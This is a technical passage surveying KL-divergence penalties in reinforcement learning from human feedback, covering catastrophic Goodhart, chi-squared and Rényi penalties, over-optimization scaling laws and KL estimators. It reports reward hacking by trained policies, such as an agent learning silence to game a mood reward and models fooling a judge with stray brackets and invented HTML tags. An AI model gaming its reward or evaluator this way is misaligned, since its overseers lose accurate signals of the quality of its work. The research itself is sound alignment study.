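This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the slope with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

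where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (Direct preference optimization derives its loss from this formula.) The best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer 1 percent of the time, and its reward is 2 points above that of every other answer. Its probability rises to 7 percent with β = 1, 36 percent with β = 0.5 and 97 percent with β = 0.25.

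*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), so it is highest only when π equals π*.

People use a KL penalty in the hope that the reward model is accurate close to the reference policy. The reward model was usually trained on comparisons of answers written by the reference policy or a similar model. A policy that stays close to the reference should produce similar answers, which the reward model can score correctly.

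An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. But language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the penalty has to work for rare answers too. Raising the total probability of a group of answers from p to q costs at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The cost is roughly proportional to q but grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For 1 nat, a policy can take a kind of answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times and give it almost 10 percent of the time. How much harm this does depends on how wrong the reward is for such answers.

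### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the sum of an answer's true value V and an error X. They show that the KL penalty's effect depends on how often extreme errors occur among the reference policy's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as the power law t^−2 does. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

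If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. For example, suppose both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy raises the average of each by 1/β, so true value rises by 1 point at a KL divergence of 1 nat when β = 1, and by 10 points at 100 nats when β = 0.1. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, nine tenths of the increase in proxy reward is error, but true value still rises by 1/β.

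The theorem needs slightly thinner tails than its wording suggests. An exponential tail counts as light, but if the error's tail is e^−t, Z is infinite for every β up to 1, so no best policy exists and the limit as β goes to zero is undefined. The conclusion holds for tails thinner than any exponential, including normal ones.

If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers gets a reward above 10,000, and the policy otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. The table shows the KL divergence of this policy for two different tails.

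| Chance of a reward above t | Chance above 10,000 before training | KL cost (nats) | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^−2 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 20 |
| e^−t | e^−10,000 | 10 | 10 |

Under the exponential tail, raising the average reward by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. Under the power law, the required divergence falls as the reward threshold rises. For example, making rewards above 10 billion occur once in 10 million answers raises the average by 2,000 with a divergence of only about 3 millionths of a nat.

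A policy like this matches the reference policy almost all the time, so if true value is light-tailed, average true value hardly changes even though the proxy reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result holds even if true value and error are not independent, but it depends on the light tail. If some answers can do enormous damage, the same arithmetic allows a large loss of true value with almost no KL penalty.

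The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, and true value might then grow too. They worry more about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, which also caps the true value a policy can gain. Once the average reward is large, a policy can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

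Capping the reward of each answer removes the heavy tail, but it introduces another error if extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

### Tests of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that one plot of Starling's scores on random tokens contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Another statistic for the same scores was consistent with a light tail.

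Samples of this size reveal little about the tail in the example above. If one text in 100 million had a reward over 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would have only a 0.03 percent chance of including one. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model's log probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence for 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. With the same KL divergence, a policy could draw every answer from the highest-reward 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's texts.

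These results suggest that the rewards, and so probably the errors, were light-tailed. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a newer reward model. Under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This doesn't contradict the earlier tests, because it describes rewards under the trained policy, while the theorem concerns rewards under the reference policy. But it shows that training can find extreme rewards that ordinary sampling would probably miss.

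Light-tailed errors aren't enough for a KL penalty to limit the harm if error is related to true value, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably is. In practice, true quality can fall during training while the proxy reward still rises, which researchers call over-optimization. Independent, light-tailed errors wouldn't cause this. It may happen because the answers with the largest errors also have features that people dislike, such as padding or flattery.

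An example from the same paper shows how easily the favorable theorem can fail. True value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is exactly right for answers whose value is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre answers in between, the reward's error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value tends to 0 as selection for high rewards gets stricter. The correct limit is 1, because the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to reach a given reward. With either limit, true value stops improving while the proxy reward keeps rising.

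### A reference policy that is itself a prediction

Relying on a KL penalty also assumes that the reference policy is safe to stay close to. A language model's reference policy is a learned prediction of what people would write, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the penalty unreliable. If people never take a certain action but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the people's KL divergence from the model is only about 0.001, so further imitation training would have little left to correct. A policy that copies the model exactly would incur no KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

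The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts what people do, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. Both programs fit past data equally well. If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. An agent can wait for the event and maximize reward from then on, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

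More training data helps very little. It rules out programs that switch after events people have already experienced, but new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The penalty could therefore permit behavior that the imitated people would never choose, even after the imitator has trained on an enormous amount of data.

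No real model works like this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher, while Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

The agents learned to say nothing, because when both sides stayed silent, the student's empty replies counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once a conversation contained several empty lines, the original Mixtral model predicted more of them too. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the original model's better than the 10-nat agents' 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89 percent of the time.

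A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy switch entirely to a kind of conversation that makes up one in 22,000 of the reference policy's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers friendly remarks with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their average KL divergence per token was lower. A small KL divergence per token is therefore little reassurance for a long conversation.

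The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unwanted behavior with only a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behavior. A reward for the student's mood would also be a poor guide to teaching under any penalty.

One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.3, the imitator gives it 0. It uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If the true model of the people is among those considered, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the people would. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit is then within the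 same limit of the people's policy. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it may ask for help often at first.

Learned reference policies can also fail by being overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained reference policies for simulated robots on expert demonstrations. Far from the demonstrations, these policies put almost all their probability on a narrow range of actions without good evidence for them. For normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the squared difference in means divided by twice the reference policy's variance, so a difference of 1 adds 50 nats to the divergence if the reference policy's standard deviation is 0.1, and 5,000 if it is 0.01. The penalty then pulled the robots towards poor actions and made learning slow and unstable. A reference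 policy whose uncertainty grew away from the demonstrations solved the problem.

### Errors that the comparisons can't reveal

A reward model can have a tiny average error on the reference policy's answers and still cause a large loss when a policy maximizes it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one question and four possible answers. The numbers below are for 1,000 comparisons.

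| Answer | Reference policy's probability | True reward | Possible learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dull | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |

If the developers sample both answers in each comparison from the reference policy, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither the good nor the bad answer appears in the data. The learned reward in the last column then fits the comparisons exactly as well as the true reward. Its average error over the reference policy's answers is 0.001. But with β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the bad answer 96 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02.

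The transfer condition fails here because training moves the policy to answers on which nobody has checked the reward. A stronger penalty would have worked in this example, since β = 0.2 raises the average true reward to 0.46. But Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate example that in some cases no choice of β works well, because any penalty strong enough to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward also keeps it from improving enough.

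### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with one that reacts more strongly to large increases in an answer's probability. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y).

It has a direct connection to the reward model's accuracy. The average error on the new policy's answers equals the average, over the reference policy's answers, of the error times π/π_ref. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

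(average error under π)² ≤ (1 + χ²) × (average squared error under π_ref).

A reward model that is accurate for the reference policy is also accurate for every policy with a small chi-squared divergence from it. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, which grows much more slowly than the ratio itself.

With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy is π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β), where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, an answer can become at most about 20 times as likely under this penalty, compared with up to e^20, or about 485 million, times under the KL penalty. The next table shows the effect of both penalties in the four-answer example with the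 wrong learned reward.

| β | Bad answer, KL | True reward, KL | Bad answer, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.6% | 0.49 |

The same β doesn't make the KL and chi-squared penalties equally strong. The advantage of chi-squared here is that it works across a wide range of β, which matters because developers can't choose β by looking at the true reward.

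Chi-squared preference optimization applies this idea to human comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the direct preference optimization loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The added ratio corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm corresponds to a KL penalty that keeps every answer's probability above zero, as the derivation requires.

Huang and colleagues prove that the trained policy's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most about

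V e^(2R) √(C log(N/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the highest possible reward, N is the number of policies in the family, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. V limits the reward differences that the policies can imply, and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. C is 1 when the comparison policy is the reference policy, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference policy. Direct preference optimization has no such guarantee, because its bound depends on how well the data cover every policy in the family.

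The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt, and that the developers sampled the compared answers from the reference policy. The policy family must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and training must find the minimum of the loss. The bound also requires a β suited to the comparison policy. If developers don't know enough to choose that β, a general choice gives a bound that grows with C instead of its square root. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how errors grow than for estimating how many comparisons a developer needs.

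Huang and colleagues also consider preferences that can't be represented by giving each response a score. They prove that, for such preferences, no guarantee can depend only on how well the data cover one comparison policy. A version of the method that trains the policy against itself has a weaker guarantee, which requires the data to cover more policies.

### Rényi divergences

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

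D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) when α = 2. Higher orders give more weight to the answers whose probability has risen most. In the power-law example, a policy that gets rewards above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats but an order-2 divergence of 4.6 nats. For the policy that gets rewards above 10 billion once in 10 million answers, the KL divergence is 3 millionths of a nat and the order-2 divergence is 13.8 nats.

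Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the proxy reward can rise, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The reward must be sub-Weibull, meaning the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to constant factors. The theorem doesn't cover the example above, because its t^−2 tail falls more slowly. But Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a finite limit for this tail if the Rényi order is above 2.

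Both limits apply to the proxy reward, not to true value. They rule out unlimited gains from rare errors, but a policy can still exploit ordinary errors and end up worse than the reference policy. Preventing that requires further assumptions about how the proxy relates to true value.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. They measured quality by the "gold reward", the score from a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and leveled off. All runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty rather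 than its different shape.

A different divergence can also be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves between actions. They prove that, under this limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward. This happens even if the reference policy copies trusted people perfectly, because moving probability to an action they would never take uses up no more of the limit than moving it to one they often take.

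### Penalizing the states a policy visits

Over many steps, an agent can choose almost the same actions as the reference policy and still end up somewhere very different, like a car that keeps steering slightly too far left. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy measures has the same weakness with heavy tails, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty instead.

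Their theory assumes that the proxy and true rewards are correlated over the states and actions of the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations the reference policy never reaches. If the correlation is ρ and the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy is s, the method maximizes the proxy reward minus s√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty is therefore stronger when the correlation is lower.

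Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this method's worst-case guarantee weak and derive another. They measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy and split the true reward into ρ times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with it. If the proxy reward rises by g, the true reward rises by at least

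ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − g²).

With ρ = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 and 0.2 at a divergence of 2. At a divergence of 4 the bound is −0.24, so it no longer rules out harm. Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximize this bound, which is the same as maximizing the gain under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, a pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. Penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalties on actions in all four settings, and results usually depended less on the penalty's strength with chi-squared than with KL. Liu and colleagues later achieved better worst-case results than this method in five environments.

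Both guarantees require that the reference policy visit every state the new policy visits and that the rewards have finite variance, which rules out a t^−2 tail. Training also needs an estimate of the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, usually from another neural network. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of this estimate was crucial. Developers must also know or assume a value for the correlation ρ, and measuring it requires the true reward for at least a sample of the reference policy's behavior.

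## What does a KL penalty do in real training runs?

The theorems in the previous section describe the best policy under a KL penalty, but they don't show whether training with the penalty produces better answers than training without it. In some experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, while in others it prevented a near-total collapse. The comparison is harder because many training programs don't optimize the penalty that their authors write down.

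### The gold-reward experiment

To measure over-optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of very many answers, and paying people to judge them all would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy and plotted the proxy and gold rewards against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

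They optimized with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves, where a and b are fitted constants:

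- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

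In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every proxy, while b shrank as the proxies grew, so larger proxies had higher and later peaks. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is a failure of the transfer condition. Collecting new labels during training should therefore help. Suppose developers retrain the proxy k times and the policy covers a distance of d/k each time. The formula then predicts a total of

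k · (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b d log k,

so retraining adds b d log k. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up, and the researchers didn't test it.

### The penalty as early stopping

The runs described so far had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight β. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurably better gold reward. A stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on the same gold-reward curve.

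The theory predicts the first of these results. The best policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, but the theorem does not apply to the gold reward.

The penalty can still be useful. If the gold reward peaks at 10 nats, a run that settles there gives better answers than one that continues to 100 nats. A developer who trains on human preferences has no gold reward with which to locate the peak, but a penalty at least makes the run settle somewhere, however long training continues. Stopping training at a chosen KL divergence would achieve the same thing, and either way the developer has to guess the right value. The experiment counts against the stronger claim that the penalty steers a policy towards better changes at the same distance from the reference.

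Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so even the runs with β = 0 were somewhat constrained.

The experiment also showed that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n sampling to raise the gold reward, and also to lower it. A KL budget that suits one method may therefore not suit another.

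### Newer tests of the penalty

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained a smaller judge, based on Qwen3-14B, to predict its scores, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B to maximize the smaller judge's scores. The policy exploited the smaller judge to a similar degree with no KL penalty and with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

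These penalties were all weak. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), divides rewards by their standard deviation among the answers sampled for a question. If one answer scores a standard deviation higher than another, the formula for the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against the other by e^10, or about 22,000. The experiment therefore shows that weak penalties fail, but not what a much stronger one would do.

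In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found cases where the KL penalty helps a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. In others, a small language model that was shown the correct solution judged the answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems the trained models solved. The last column gives results for a different penalty, explained below.

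| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty made no difference or did harm with the rule, but with the judge it kept the larger model from collapsing to 1.9 percent. Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Only the smaller model's figures are averaged over several runs, so the size of the larger model's collapse is uncertain.

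Early stopping might also have prevented that collapse, since accuracy peaked early in an unpenalized run with the judge. But another experiment in the paper suggests that the penalty can do more than early stopping. The researchers used a learned reward model to train models on general requests, and stopped each run early. The 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat the reference answers 52.8 percent of the time with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent without one. If the penalty only selected a point on a fixed curve, a well-timed stop would have closed this gap. The comparison favors the penalty somewhat, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the best.

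They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. Each period multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so after i periods the factor is exp(ir/β), the same as in a single run with weight β/i. In practice, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a summarization task from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed β matched its gold reward. Two of the three other models also improved. The quality of these policies therefore depended on the path training took as well as on their distance from the reference.

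Ackermann and colleagues explain this by how sharply the reward changes around a policy. Training for longer between resets leads to flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward, and in their tests the reward model was more accurate there. The gradient penalty in the table favors these regions directly by penalizing the squared length of the gradient, and it had the best result in every row. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text. A proxy could also be wrong throughout a flat region.

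### How much KL the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold reward, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The proof assumes a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p, and the reference policy chooses among the relevant answers without regard to their rewards. The proof bounds the gain in two ways.

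The first limit comes from the KL budget. For any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the log of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Taking f to be t times an answer's reward above the mean gives, for normal rewards,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no gain on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given question, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average. The gain is therefore at most the smaller of the two limits, and Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor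 of this bound.

Suppose 1 percent of answers are relevant to a question. With 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, so the bound stops rising once the KL budget reaches 5.3 nats, and the largest gain is 3.3σ. With a million comparisons, the useful budget rises to 9.9 nats and the largest gain to 4.5σ. A developer who collected the extra data but kept the budget at 5.3 nats would still be limited to 3.3σ. Once 2pM is much larger than 1, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by about 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p. In best-of-n sampling, n can therefore grow in proportion to M.

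In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold reward across values of n. For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M. The results were similar when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty, and when they made about a third of the labels wrong.

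These results clearly show diminishing returns, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. In the same test, log M explained 99.0 percent, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When scaled to agree at both ends of that range, they differ by at most about 4 percent of the total rise.

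The theory's assumptions also differ greatly from the experiment's conditions. A reward model is useful because it generalizes to answers that nobody compared, but the theory assumes independent rewards, which rule out such generalization. Taken literally, the theorem allows no gain on new questions whose answers never appeared in a comparison. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well the data generalize across questions. This makes the formula easier to apply, but p then has no direct measurement.

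Over-optimization doesn't occur in the theory either, because its ideal proxy is each answer's expected reward given the data, and a larger KL budget never lowers the average true reward of a policy that maximizes this proxy. So log(pM) is the point where extra KL stops helping. Real proxies can start to do harm before or after that point. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with trained policies as next steps.

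### The same curve without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested direct preference optimization and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments trained Pythia models of three sizes with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

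The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse from then on. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic function of d, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than any exact formula for it.

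Larger models over-optimized less, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. In the gold-reward experiment, a larger reward model helped, but policy size made almost no difference. One likely reason for the different results is that methods such as IPO use the policy itself as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### Estimating the penalty

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from the answers the policy actually samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the two most common estimators. For a sampled token, let ρ be the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. Then

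K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K1 and K3 are both unbiased, meaning their average over many samples equals the KL divergence. In the first section's example, the reference policy gives two answers a probability of one half each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. K1 is 0.59 for the first answer and −1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.14 for the first and 2.39 for the second. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.37, the correct value. Developers often prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

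Training needs the slope of the KL divergence, however, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong slope. If k(y) is the estimate for answer y, changing a weight affects the average of k in two ways:

slope = Σ π(y) · (change in k(y)) + Σ k(y) · (change in π(y)).

The first sum comes from changes in the estimate for a given answer, and the second comes from changes in how often the policy gives that answer. Programs usually include only one of them. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, the software differentiates it with the sampled answers held fixed, which gives the first sum. If the developer instead subtracts the estimate from the reward, the algorithm treats it as a fixed number for each answer, which gives the second.

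In the example, the KL divergence has a slope of log 9, or 2.20, with respect to the first answer's probability. A penalty with this slope pushes that probability down from 0.9 towards one half. The table compares the slope from each configuration with the outcome of the training runs by Shah and colleagues.

| Configuration | Slope in the example (correct value 2.20) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
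| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise to training without restraining the policy. K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference here. It is largest for the second answer, which the policy already gives too rarely, so subtracting it from the reward makes that answer rarer still.

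Adding the K3 estimate of the KL divergence to the loss pushes the policy in the right direction but with the wrong strength. Its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, which Shah and colleagues suggest may explain why training stays stable. GRPO made this surrogate very common, and it works even though it doesn't optimize the objective its users write down.

The training runs used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on competition math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partially or completely at every value of β. K1 in the loss was unstable at some values for Qwen and at most values for Llama. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, it improved Qwen's scores over K3 in the loss by an average of 6 percent on math and 19 percent on college science questions, which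 were not part of the training. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. Including both sums also gives the correct slope with either estimator, and these versions also did better than K3 in the loss.

These experiments used math problems with known answers, so they show how an incorrect gradient affects learning, but not whether a correct one would reduce over-optimization of a learned reward. That question matters for interpreting the test by Liu and colleagues because their GRPO objective puts the penalty in the loss.

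Clipping can change the objective further. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse programs that limit log(π/π_ref) to the range from −τ to τ so that rare, extreme samples don't destabilize training. If τ = 5, an answer that has become a million times as likely counts as 5 nats instead of 13.8. The penalty on an answer can never exceed βτ, so it can't outweigh an exploit that adds more reward than this, however far the policy drifts. A smaller τ reduces the noise in the estimate but increases the error from clipping, which more data can't remove.

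### Training without a KL term

Many developers now leave the penalty out, especially when a program can check the answers, as in math and coding. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with such rewards has generally dropped it, citing the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL loss term, according to Shah and colleagues.

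Dropping the penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point and saves the memory that the reference policy would occupy. Results on tasks with checkable answers mostly support dropping it. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, smaller values of β gave better results on math, and a model learning to predict the inputs and outputs of code did best with no penalty.

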